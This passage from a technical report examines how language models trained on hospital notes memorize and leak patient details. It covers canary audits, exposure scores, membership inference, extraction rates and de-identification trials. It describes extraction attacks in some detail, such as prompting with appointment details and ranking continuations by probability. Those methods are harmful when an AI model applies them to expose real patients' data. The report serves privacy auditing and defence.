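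A model trained on de-identified notes can still memorize the remaining text. *Me-LLaMA* describes a medical model with 13 billion parameters trained on de-identified hospital notes and medical literature. When Li and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of a note from MIMIC-III, it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens 15.3% of the time. A smaller Llama 2 model without the medical training did so 0.1% of the time. Li and colleagues did not separate template text from personal details, so it is unclear how much of the reproduced text would harm a patient.

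An attacker would need another way to find the right note, such as part of its text or an unusual combination of facts. The attack with public facts alone, which used occupation and family details but no name, gives some idea of how well this might work. It did no better than chance, but those facts were fairly ordinary, and Ronaghi and colleagues did not test a prompt as distinctive as a retired piano tuner with Erdheim–Chester disease. A model trained on notes without names might also rely more on such details, since it would have nothing else to distinguish one patient from another. Programs that remove identifiers also miss some of them.

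Ronaghi and colleagues tested a model that continues text, before any training to answer questions or follow instructions. Training it for chat could make it less likely to continue a note word for word, but could also make it more likely to answer a direct question about a patient.

Some evidence suggests that later training doesn't erase what a model has memorized. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron-7B, a model trained on medical literature, to answer exam questions. When given a short opening, the model reproduced passages of at least 50 tokens from 8.9% of the clinical guidelines in its training data before fine-tuning and 7.9% afterwards. With the longest openings, the two versions shared 87% of their reproduced passages, although the overlap was as low as 50% for research abstracts. This fine-tuning was not meant to protect privacy, so training a model to refuse requests for personal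 data might work better.

The order of training also matters. The Llama 3 model that reproduced identifiers from the Yale records was trained to follow instructions before Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on those records. So a hospital that fine-tunes a ready-made chat model can't assume that the earlier training will keep its patients' details private.

A deployed system can add other protections, such as output filters or limits on who can use it. These help less if the attacker is an authorized user. For example, a billing employee may have access to the hospital's assistant and know the date of Anna Miller's appointment, but not have permission to read her notes.

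## Audits: planting test records and measuring what a model reveals

A hospital that worries about the billing employee can attack its own model first. It knows what is in the training data and can add records to it. Most privacy audits rely on invented records, called canaries, which an auditor plants in the data before training and tries to recover afterwards. This puts no patient at risk, and the auditor knows what each canary contains and how often it occurs.

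### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced the method of planting test records in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). In their simplest example, they added one sentence containing an invented Social Security number to a standard text dataset, trained a model on it and asked the model to complete the sentence. They also tested Smart Compose, Google's model for suggesting how to finish sentences in emails.

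Suppose the hospital plants a note about an invented patient whose phone number starts with 01632 and ends in six random digits. After training, the auditor computes the probability the model gives to each of the million possible endings and sorts them from most to least likely. If R is the set of candidates, the exposure of the planted number s is

$$\text{exposure}(s)=\log_2|R|-\log_2\text{rank}(s)$$

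| Rank of the planted number | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.93 |
| 2 | 18.93 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 |
| 500,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 |

A number that the model has not memorized lands in the middle of the list on average, so *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) gives about 1 as the exposure to expect without memorization. By chance, about one unmemorized number in a thousand has an exposure of 10 or more. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) planted ten six-digit numbers, 20 times each, and reported the highest exposure among them. Without memorization, the highest of ten exposures would typically be about 4.

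*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out that the maximum score depends on the number of candidates. In a version Jagielski describes, the auditor ranks each canary against a random sample of withheld canaries instead of every possible value. With 3,000 withheld canaries, the maximum is only 11.6 bits, so scores from audits with different candidate sets are not comparable.

A number can have high exposure even if the model is unlikely to print it. If training raises the number's probability only from one in a million to one in ten thousand, it will probably rank first and score 19.93, but it will hardly ever appear in generated text. Exposure can therefore detect slight memorization that generation tests miss. But an attacker who can see the model's probabilities could do the same ranking and would find the number on the first guess, so high exposure is a greater concern for a hospital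 that lets users see token probabilities than for one that shows them only text.

### How the choice of canary changes the result

Developers of large models have often planted random tokens as canaries (test text inserted into the training data) and concluded that their models memorize little, while researchers who attack such models have extracted a good deal of training data. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the disagreement to the choice of canary, because attackers find whatever is easiest to extract, while developers do not necessarily plant text that is easy to memorize.

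Panda and colleagues made canaries by adding a single secret token to the end of each of a set of ordinary passages. They fine-tuned ten models on conversations that included some of these canaries, with each planted canary appearing about once in training. They then used a simple membership test to try to distinguish the planted canaries from the withheld ones. The table shows the share of planted canaries the test identified at a 1% false-positive rate, for three of the models and five ways of choosing the secret token.

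| Secret token | Qwen2.5-0.5B | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2% | 42.8% | 44.2% |
| One the model thinks unlikely | 7.2% | 50.4% | 39.2% |
| One of the rarest in the data | 15.0% | 56.0% | 49.6% |
| One that forms a rare pair | 19.2% | 59.0% | 52.4% |
| Added to the vocabulary for the audit | 49.6% | 56.4% | 28.2% |

The best-known result is the rise from 4.2% to 49.6% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The higher figure comes from new tokens, which the model had never seen, while rare existing tokens gave 15.0%. Training adjusts an input token's embedding only when that token occurs, so even one occurrence changes a new token's behavior noticeably. With Llama, new tokens did worse than random ones. A higher learning rate nearly doubled the share to 54.6%, but made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

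The results also depended on the training task. In these tests, the models learned to predict only the secret token, not the passage before it. When Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained to predict the whole text, as a model that learns to continue patient notes would be, the test detected 13.2% of the canaries with new tokens. It detected only 0.8% of those with random tokens, which is no better than guessing.

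None of Anna Miller's identifiers resembles a brand-new token, so the 49.6% is a stress-test result, not an estimate of how many phone numbers an attacker could detect.

Stress tests are most useful for checking differential privacy, because that guarantee has to hold for every possible record. Panda and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a promised epsilon of 4 and used the success of their membership test to calculate a lower bound on the real epsilon. The bound averaged 0.97 with new tokens and 0.09 with random ones. A bound above 4 would have revealed an error in the training program. The results showed no error, but the real epsilon could still be higher than 0.97. The test made 100 guesses, and even if all of them had been right, the bound would have been only 2.99 at 99% confidence.

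### Unusual text, repetition and trainable capacity

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) compared longer canaries of 60 tokens each. They fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on about 466,000 emails from the energy company Enron. For each type of canary, they made 6,000 examples, planted a random 3,000 and withheld the rest as a control.

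| Type | How they made it |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | Drew 60 tokens at random from a vocabulary of about 260,000 |
| Rare pair | Alternated two tokens that each occur once in the training data |
| Real emails | Took Enron emails that were not in the training data |
| Half-real emails | Kept the first 30 tokens of a real email and had the model write the rest |
| Personal details | Filled a template with an invented name, age, address, degree, job and phone number |
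| Generated emails | Asked the model for a realistic company email, at temperatures from 0.8 to 3 |

A higher temperature makes the model choose less likely tokens more often. If the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes these to 0.75 and 0.25. At 0.8, the generated emails read like ordinary office messages, and at 3 they look much like random tokens.

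The researchers planted each canary 1, 3, 10 or 30 times and ran two tests. The membership test scored each canary c by how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of its whole text:

$$\text{score}(c)=\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(c)}{p_{\text{before}}(c)}$$

In the reconstruction test, the model received the first 50 tokens of a canary and had to produce the last 10. The researchers counted the planted canaries it completed and subtracted the number of withheld ones it completed, to correct for endings it could guess without memorizing them.

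Very unusual emails, generated at high temperatures, were the easiest to detect in the membership test. Completely random tokens were weak canaries unless they appeared 30 times, so more randomness helps only up to a point. In the reconstruction test, moderately unusual emails, generated at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5, worked better as canaries than every other type. As in the experiments on rarity, a large gain in probability did not make a text easy to reproduce.

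The best temperature also depended on how much of the model could change. Mitchell and colleagues tested this on a smaller Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, using ten copies of each canary. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, whose size depends on their rank.

| What training could change | Temperature of the easiest canaries to detect |
|---|---|
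| Matrices of rank 4 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Matrices of rank 16 | 1.5 |
| Matrices of rank 64 | 2 |
| All the model's weights | anything above 1, including random tokens |

A model with little trainable capacity mostly memorizes text that it could already predict fairly well. An audit that plants only random tokens could therefore pass a small LoRA model that has memorized many ordinary notes. The wrong canaries can also hide a failure of privacy training. When the researchers trained the smaller model with very little privacy noise, only the canaries that were generated emails showed a leak above the level they considered worrying.

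These results come from one collection of emails and one family of models. Ten copies of 3,000 canaries replaced 6.4% of the training emails. A hospital would want to plant far fewer invented patients, which would make weak leaks harder to detect.

### Canaries that resemble patient notes

The canaries with personal details most resemble what a hospital wants to protect, but the generated emails were easier to detect and reconstruct. Testing only a fixed template could therefore underestimate the risk for patients with unusual notes. A hospital would do better to plant complete invented notes in its own format, with random phone and record numbers, covering both common complaints and rare diseases.

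Invented numbers should be repeated about as often as numbers in real notes. Some should appear once, as Anna Miller's phone number does, and others should appear in forty notes about the same invented patient. For each planted patient, the auditor should create a similar one and leave it out of the training data. The prompts should include information a real attacker might have, such as the details in an appointment reminder.

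For identifiers, only an exact match should count as extraction. Mitchell and colleagues also counted endings with up to five wrong tokens, which makes sense for an email.

### Leaks through synthetic text

Some organizations keep the fine-tuned model private and release only text it has written, hoping that synthetic patient notes will reveal nothing about real patients. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested this with film reviews, news articles and pairs of short sentences. They planted about half of 1,000 canaries in each collection, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on it, and had the model write a synthetic collection of the same size. An attacker who saw only the synthetic text could tell planted canaries from withheld ones with an AUC of up to 0.74 for reviews, 0.68 for news and 0.77 for sentence pairs.

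The synthetic text did not contain copies of the canaries. The best attack counted pairs of neighbouring words. In one test on film reviews, an average of 29.6 of a canary's word pairs appeared somewhere in the synthetic text if the canary was in the training data, compared with 28.0 if it was not. Searching synthetic notes for copied sentences would therefore miss this kind of leak.

The synthetic text leaked much less than the model itself. A canary had to occur 8 to 16 times as often to be as easy to detect from synthetic text as from the model. Very unusual canaries are the easiest to detect with access to the model, but they had almost no effect on the synthetic text, because a model prompted for a film review seldom produces anything so strange. Canaries with a natural beginning and an unusual ending were easier to detect from synthetic text. For film reviews, the AUC was 0.673 for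 entirely generated canaries and 0.760 for those with 30 natural words at the start.

Meeus and colleagues also fine-tuned the model with differential privacy at an epsilon of 8. The AUC of their best attack then fell to between 0.48 and 0.52, about chance. Without differential privacy, the AUC in the same test was 0.620 for reviews, 0.654 for news and only 0.534 for sentence pairs, so the reviews and news are better evidence that privacy training helped.

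Mitchell and colleagues later found a stronger attack. They had their fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails, trained a new copy of Gemma on those emails and ran the membership and reconstruction tests on the new copy. Training collects many faint traces that counting word pairs misses. The attack could even reconstruct the endings of some canaries, although it was still clearly weaker than an attack on the original model. (The paper's pseudocode appears to add the planted canaries to the new copy's training data, which would invalidate the test. The written description does not, and the weaker results suggest that the experiments didn't either.)

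For a hospital, releasing synthetic notes is safer than releasing the model. But a detail that doctors have pasted into forty notes is repeated in the way that made canaries detectable in these tests.

### Auditing a finished model

Canaries can't help audit a model that was trained without them. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) instead uses random strings already in the data, such as shortened web addresses, cryptocurrency addresses and hashes (strings that programs compute to identify files). Web text contains many of these, and the researchers found 16,989 in one large collection.

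Anyone who knows how such a string is generated can make more of the same kind. For each real string, Rossi and colleagues generated 127 alternatives and ranked all 128 by the model's scores. If the model never trained on the real strings, they should be spread evenly through the rankings. If they tend to stand out, the model probably trained on the collection they came from.

The signal was weak for single strings. With Pythia-12B, a simple membership test had an AUC of 0.718 for strings from the code-sharing site GitHub, but only 0.503 for those from the programmers' forum Stack Exchange. Pooling 100 strings and several membership scores worked much better. For every collection in a model's training data, the probability of such uneven rankings arising by chance was below 1%. For collections not in the data, it was between 7% and 96%, so none were wrongly flagged. However, there were only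 seven such tests, and some involved closely related models.

The alternatives must have exactly the same format as the real strings. When the generated strings differed in details such as capitalization, the test flagged data that the model had never seen.

A test that compares an identifier with equally likely alternatives is difficult to apply to most identifiers in patient notes. Hospitals may issue record numbers in order, and phone numbers depend on place and provider, so an auditor cannot generate such alternatives by drawing numbers at random. Random codes that computer systems attach to documents or messages would work better, if the hospital left them in the training text. Even then, the test would show that the model had trained on the hospital's notes, not that anyone could extract a patient's details.

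### Telling memory from guessing

A random canary has the advantage that nobody can guess it. Real identifiers are often partly predictable, so an auditor who extracts one has to ask whether the model could have produced it without training on it. Luo and colleagues, who found that most recovered email addresses were already implied by the prompt, measure this with a cue score. For a prompt p and an identifier s, it is the length of the longest run of characters they share, divided by the length of the identifier:

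$$c(s,p)=\frac{\text{longest shared run}}{\text{length of } s}$$

If the prompt contains the fax number 01632 960143 and the model produces the phone number 01632 960142, the two numbers share the first 10 of 11 digits, which gives a score of about 0.91. An auditor can count only the successes with a low score.

Luo and colleagues tested three kinds of prompt. These are the results for their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

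| Prompt | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 tokens before the identifier | recovered 1.08% | recovered 0.23% |
| The owner's name, sometimes with another detail | recovered 0.06% | recovered under 0.01% |
| A general request for a list, in 640,000 attempts for each type | 140 real addresses | 2,074 real numbers |

About 80% of the email addresses the models recovered from names were at large public providers, mainly Gmail, and they closely followed the owner's name. The few phone numbers recovered this way were all Russian, and their digits also appeared in the person's email address. The general requests produced none of the addresses or numbers recovered by the other prompts, and some of the addresses they did produce were generic ones beginning with "info" or "service". An invented number may also match a real one by chance, because a web corpus contains so many.

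Filtering by cue score can undercount memorization, because it leaves out addresses the model could have guessed, and the model may have memorized some of those too. The near-zero rates after filtering are therefore a conservative count and don't rule out further memorization.

Luo and colleagues also found that the probability of an identifier rose with the cue score in much the same way whether or not the models had trained on the text. A high probability alone is therefore poor evidence of memorization. Withheld examples are the better remedy because they show how often the same prompt succeeds by guessing. In a planted audit, these are withheld canaries; in the study of family-practice notes, they were matched patients outside the training data.

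### What membership tests are good for

Membership tests do poorly on models trained on huge collections of web text, probably in part because training usually uses each text only once. Luo and colleagues tried eight tests on about 24,500 passages with email addresses and got average AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60. Even these averages are slightly inflated, because the researchers counted any AUC below 0.5 as if it were the same distance above 0.5.

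A test that does poorly on average can still be right about most of the texts it ranks highest, as the strong attack by Hayes and colleagues was, so a poor average does not mean that everyone is safe. If a hospital's audit reports an AUC of 0.55, it should also report how many planted patients the test identified at a low false-positive rate.

Membership scores are more useful for checking text that an attacker has already extracted. Al Sahili and colleagues gave GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and generated 20 continuations of each. Simply choosing the continuation with the highest probability gave the exact text for 50.8% of the passages. The best of ten more elaborate membership scores raised this only to 51.0%. (The benchmark they used contains passages that are fairly easy to extract, so these rates are not typical.)

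The scores were much better at distinguishing correct from wrong continuations among those chosen. Probability alone had an AUC of 0.826, and the best score had an AUC of 0.879. If an attacker has 1,000 continuations, 508 of them correct, and keeps only those above a probability threshold that 5% of the wrong ones pass, about 189 correct and 25 wrong continuations remain. About 88% of those kept are therefore correct.

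This matters more for fine-tuned models, which can reveal many more identifiers. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on Enron emails, including 2,000 with phone numbers. They then gave the models the text before each number and checked whether the most likely continuation contained the number.

| Model | 1 copy of the email | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
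| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The general rise with the number of copies is good evidence of memorization. The figures for one copy are harder to interpret, because colleagues' emails often repeat the same signatures, so a number could also appear in the 14,500 other emails in the training data. The models may also have seen the Enron emails before fine-tuning, and the study reports no comparison with numbers withheld from training. Still, these rates are far above the 0.23% that Luo and colleagues found for web text. The model's confidence also separated correct numbers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.91, so someone who extracted a phone number could often tell whether it was correct.

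### What a clean result proves

Suppose the hospital plants 300 invented patients, attacks the model once for each and recovers no phone numbers. If the true success rate were p, the chance of no success in 300 independent attempts would be

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

This is 5% when p is about 1%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but it cannot conclude that the rate is zero. If the attack worked for one patient in a thousand, an audit of this size would find nothing 74% of the time.

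| Canaries tested without a success | Highest plausible rate | Patients this could mean out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The extraction attempts have to be independent. Trying 300 prompts on one invented patient shows little about the other invented patients, because whatever made that patient's record hard to extract affects every attempt.

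The limit also applies only to the canaries and the attack that the hospital tested. If each invented number appeared once, a clean result doesn't measure the risk to details that doctors copied into forty notes. The model trained on family-practice notes revealed diagnoses when prompted with the details of a visit, but an audit that used public facts as prompts would have found little. Attackers may also try many times or think of better prompts after the audit. For these reasons, Mitchell and colleagues call a good audit result necessary but often insufficient, and recommend also using formal methods such as DP-SGD.

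### When a model counts as anonymous

In the European Union, an audit's result can have legal consequences, because data protection law does not apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 of 17 December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It said that authorities should judge each case separately (EDPB, 2024).

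A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone will extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data from its answers, intentionally or not. The EDPB's opinion requires this likelihood to be "insignificant" but sets no number. The assessment must consider all the means that the model's owner or another person is reasonably likely to use. According to Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection*, these include membership inference and attacks that reconstruct training data.

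The burden of proof is on the organization responsible for the model. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* explains that it must be able to show evidence of anonymity, and IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* adds that it should document how likely extraction is. (IAPP is an association of privacy professionals.)

An audit with 300 canaries would be weak evidence for a hospital with 100,000 patients, because it could not rule out a 1% exposure rate, which would affect a thousand of them. The choice of attack also matters, and an assessment that left out prompts containing appointment details would be hard to defend.

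The opinion builds on 2014 guidance on anonymization, which IAPP expected the board to update. A hospital that relies on the opinion should check whether newer guidance has changed the test.

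## Trials of changes to the data before training

If an audit finds that a model reveals patients' details, the hospital can remove identifiers from its notes, delete repeated text or replace rare details with broader ones, then retrain the model. Researchers have measured extraction after the first two changes, though mostly on legal cases, web pages and computer security records. A literature search found no such measurement on text for replacing rare details, so the benefit of doing so is still an assumption.

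### How many identifiers the programs find

A de-identification program's recall is the share of identifiers it finds. Its precision is the share of its removals that really were identifiers.

A deidentification program that does well on one hospital's notes can do poorly on another's. Moore, Ranisau and colleagues (2023), in *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes*, ran six programs on six collections of medical text. One program, a language model trained on American hospital records, found 72% of the names in other records from the same collection, but only 39% of those in nursing notes from a Boston hospital. Two programs based on rules and dictionaries found 97% of the names in the nursing notes, but they had an advantage because their developers had built them on notes from that hospital. On radiology reports from a children's hospital in Toronto, the trained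 model found 14% of names and no program found more than 57%.

Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, compared newer programs on the Boston nursing notes and on discharge summaries from the same hospital. The summaries contained invented identifiers in place of the originals.

| Program | Nursing notes: recall | Nursing notes: precision | Summaries: recall | Summaries: precision |
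|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 96.4% |
| Stanford/Penn, a trained model | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
| Philter, rules and dictionaries | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| Burkin's program, set for precision | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| Burkin's program, set for recall | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |

Burkin's program combines fixed patterns with a language model that runs on the hospital's own computer. In the summaries, the Stanford/Penn model found over 99% of the identifiers that simple rules could recognize from context, but only 41% of the names without such clues.

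These figures overstate how much identifying text is removed, because Burkin counts an identifier as found if the program removes any part of it. Removing only "Anna" from "Anna Miller" would count. Philter removed at least part of 99.4% of the identifiers in the summaries, but only 83% of the identifiers' characters.

Programs with high recall can also delete a lot of ordinary text. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, tested programs on letters referring patients to specialists. Without adjustments, recall ranged from 76% to 99%. For all but one program, at least three quarters of the removed words were not labelled as identifiers. Some of those words were details of doctors and clinics, which the labels left out, but programs can also delete diagnoses, drugs and test results that a medical model needs.

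### Identifiers that the labels miss

Recall also depends on the labels in the test notes. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) had eight large language models remove identifiers from 100 notes about children with cancer at a Houston hospital. The models removed 414 items that the human annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these and confirmed that all were identifiers. Most were details that outsiders would not recognize, such as abbreviations of hospital names, buildings and codes for operating rooms. Older de-identification programs often missed such details too.

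The researchers then added the missing labels to ten notes. The best model's recall on those notes fell from 97.2% to 84.7%, although its output was no worse than before. They had chosen the notes with the most disagreements, so the drop across all 100 would probably be smaller. Naming the missed categories in the model's instructions raised recall on the ten notes to 98.0%, but the researchers had written those instructions after studying errors in the same collection.

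A specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify a patient, as Palacios and colleagues point out, although the abbreviation of a hospital's name does not do so by itself. Programs generally have trouble finding place names. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) tested four large language models, and none found more than 66% of locations. A smaller model trained on notes from Stanford found 79% of hospital names in Stanford notes and 39% in another collection.

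### Why 99% recall can leave the rarest names

A program with 99% recall leaves 10,000 of every million identifiers in the notes, and these are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose 50,000 of the million are rare surnames, and the program finds 90% of these and 99.5% of everything else. It misses 5,000 rare surnames and 4,750 other identifiers. Overall recall is still about 99%, but rare surnames make up about half of the identifiers that remain, up from 5% of the original million.

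Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, found a gap in recall between naming traditions. They trained several models on American hospital notes with invented American identifiers, then replaced the identifiers in other notes with names, addresses and phone numbers from other countries. BERT's recall fell from 99% to between 75% and 83%, depending on the language the identifiers came from.

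| Source of the identifiers | Recall of BERT trained on American identifiers | Recall after training on several other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 80% | 99.3% |
| Spanish | 77% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 80% | 99.7% |
| French | 83% | 99.3% |
| Bengali | 75% | 99.5% |

In the last column, the training notes contained identifiers from every source except the one being tested, so variety alone closed most of the gap. The invented identifiers came from fixed lists, and real ones may be harder for the models. For most models, recall for men's and women's names differed by less than five percentage points. The study didn't compare common and rare surnames within one language, which would be the most direct test for a name like Millichap.

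A de-identification program can also miss the same name repeatedly. If each of forty mentions of Ruth Millichap had an independent 1% chance of being missed, there would be a 33% chance of missing at least one, and in that case it would probably be only one. But a program that doesn't recognize Millichap as a name could miss all forty, and the model would then train on forty copies of the surname.

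### What models reveal after de-identification

The best-known measurement is in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023). Lukas, Salem and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with identifiers either masked or left in place. They also tried differential privacy with an epsilon of 8 for each record. The results below are for a model with 774 million parameters.

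| Test | No protection | Masked | Differential privacy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers found in freely generated text | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Missing name reconstructed from its sentence | 18% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Missing name chosen from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AUC of membership inference | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The test behind the zeros is partly circular, because the same program masked the identifiers and searched for them in the model's output. If the program doesn't recognize Millichap as a name, it leaves the surname in the training data and misses it again when the model prints it. The result shows that masking works for the identifiers the program recognizes. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge the problem and conclude that masking cannot fully prevent leakage.

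Even without the identifiers, the model had stored enough of the remaining text for an attacker to recognize many of its training sentences (AUC 0.82).

Later work found weaker protection. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) replaced every labelled identifier in legal documents with asterisks, retrained the model and repeated the attack. Extraction fell, but the overall benefit was limited. The paper gives two likely reasons: the labels missed some identifiers, and the original models may already have trained on the same public documents. A hospital's private notes would avoid the second problem, unless the base model had already trained on them.

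De-identification also has to happen before training. *R.R* (2025) describes an attack on a model trained on the original text. The attacker has a masked copy of some of that text, asks the model for possible names or dates to fill each gap, and ranks the answers. Publishing de-identified notes could therefore give attackers good prompts for a model trained on the originals.

### Deletion or realistic substitutes

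A program can delete an identifier or replace it with either a code or a realistic invented identifier. Posada and colleagues chose realistic substitutes for the notes they released. They replaced names with other names and gave record numbers new digits in the same format. They moved all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, and changed ages above 89 to 89.

The main advantage of realistic substitutes is that they make missed identifiers harder to spot. If a hospital replaces names with "[NAME]", any name left in the notes, or in a model's output, is probably real. With substitutes and 99% recall, only one name in a hundred is real, and an attacker who extracts a name can't easily tell whether it is. At 75% recall, one in four is real, so the substitutes offer much less protection.

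Replacing a surname with the same substitute throughout the notes can still reveal the real name. If the program changes Millichap to Carter in 39 notes but misses it in the fortieth, a reader can guess that Carter is the substitute. Choosing a new surname for every mention avoids this but makes the notes harder to follow. If the program then misses the real surname in five notes, that surname may be the only one that recurs, and it would appear in a model's training data more often than any substitute.

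A program can use a secret key to replace each identifier with a short code, so that the same person always gets the same code. But Lukas and colleagues warn that consistent replacements let an attacker connect sentences about one person and combine the details.

Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, tested whether models memorize such codes. They used records from computer security scans, which contain network addresses and device names. They planted 20 invented identifiers ten times each and fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They measured each identifier's exposure by ranking it against 100 similar ones. Replacing identifiers with codes reduced the exposure of the originals by 40–61%. The exposure of the codes was within 0.65 bits of the level expected by chance, so the models had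 not memorized the codes instead.

This is good evidence for using codes in structured fields, but the program did not clean free-text descriptions, and most of a patient's note is free text. None of these studies compared extraction from models trained on the same patient notes with identifiers deleted, replaced by codes, or replaced by realistic substitutes, so the choice among the three still depends mainly on the reasoning above.

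### Deleting repeated text

Deduplication removes copies of the same text from the training data. Kandpal and colleagues argued for it as a privacy measure in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), using models trained on web pages with and without duplicates. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that work from 2022 found deduplication can substantially reduce extraction.

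How much deduplication helps depends on how quickly leakage grows with the number of copies. Kandpal and colleagues found that leakage grew faster than the number of copies, while Lukas and colleagues found a roughly proportional increase for identifiers in their fine-tuned models. If the increase is proportional, reducing forty copies to one would make an identifier about forty times less likely to leak, but the remaining copy could still leak.

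Finding all the copies is difficult. *FOLD* (2026) distinguishes exact deduplication, which removes identical documents or passages, from fuzzy deduplication, which also removes near-duplicates. Fuzzy deduplication is the usual method for large text collections but is difficult to run on very large ones that keep growing.

Text copied forward from one note to the next can escape both whole-note and passage-level deduplication. Suppose two of Anna Miller's notes each contain 200 different five-word phrases and share 100 of them. Together they contain 300 different phrases, so their overlap is 33%, and a program that removes notes with at least 80% overlap would keep both. A program that looks for repeated passages of 50 words would remove long pasted paragraphs, but not the eight-word sentence "Her sister, Ruth Millichap, drives her to clinic". Lowering the limit to eight words would catch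 that sentence, along with thousands of ordinary phrases about allergies and chest pain.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues showed that near-duplicates also contribute to memorization. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that text with many exact copies often has many near-duplicates too. Earlier studies may therefore have attributed some memorization to exact copies when near-duplicates caused it, so removing only exact copies may help less than those studies suggest.

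A hospital has one advantage over developers who work with web text because it knows which notes belong to the same patient. Checking each pair of Anna Miller's forty notes takes only 780 comparisons. A program could keep the first copy of each pasted sentence and delete later copies, while leaving phrases that are common across patients. A literature search found no experiment that did this and then measured extraction.

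Even perfect deduplication would not remove facts that doctors reword from visit to visit, and the *Hubble* models leaked details from paraphrased biographies. Deduplication also would not protect Anna Miller's phone number, which is in only one note. Lukas and colleagues found that their unprotected models could leak identifiers that occurred only once.

### Making rare details less specific

Statisticians protect tables by merging small groups, and a hospital could apply the same rule to its training notes. It would count how many patients (not notes) share a combination of details and make the details broader until the group reached a minimum size. (Deleting rare entries from a tokenizer's vocabulary is a different measure, because the rare words stay in the notes.)

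| In Anna Miller's note | Less specific version | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Born 9 August 1957 | aged 65–69 | mentions of school years or retirement |
| Postcode area EX39 | South West England | names of local clinics |
| Retired piano tuner | retired | remarks about her hearing or her work |
| Erdheim–Chester disease | rare blood disorder | drugs and test results |
| Visit on 14 March 2024 | 2 May 2024, with all her dates moved 49 days | the intervals between visits |

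A model can't memorize a birth date that none of its training notes contain. But it may infer the original value from other details, as BERT did when it predicted patients' boroughs from de-identified notes, and it may memorize the rest of the note as easily as before. Testing for these effects would require training one model on the original notes and another on notes with broader values, then giving both the same prompts.

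If dates are shifted by 3 to 90 days, an attacker has at most 176 possible shifts to try, even if dates can move in either direction. All of a patient's dates move by the same amount, so anyone who works out the shift for one visit knows it for the rest. The intervals between visits also stay the same, and for a patient with forty visits they may be unique. An attacker who prompted the model with the date from an appointment reminder would be using a date that doesn't match the training data, but nobody knows how much of the leakage this would prevent.

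Protecting every combination of details also removes more information as the number of details grows. *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics* (2020) cites earlier research showing that k-anonymity loses a lot of information when records have many attributes, and that removing identifying attributes typically works better than most forms of k-anonymity. Fully protecting the diagnosis codes at Vanderbilt would have left almost no information in them.

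This would harm patients with rare diseases most. In the hypothetical hospital used to explain the long-tail argument, 5,000 uncommon types of patient each make up one patient in 10,000. A dataset of 10,000 patients contains about 3,160 of these types at least once, and a model that stored their labels could help about 32% of future patients. If the hospital merged every type with fewer than five patients, only about 18 of these types would remain separate, covering about 0.2% of future patients. The example is deliberately extreme, but merging rare diagnoses removes the examples that a model needs, according to the long-tail argument.

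It therefore makes sense to start with details that matter little for treatment. Changing "retired piano tuner" to "retired" could make Anna Miller much harder to recognize and would rarely make a medical model less useful. Changing her diagnosis would also protect her, but it would make the model less useful for later patients with the same disease.

### Removing one person's data can expose another's

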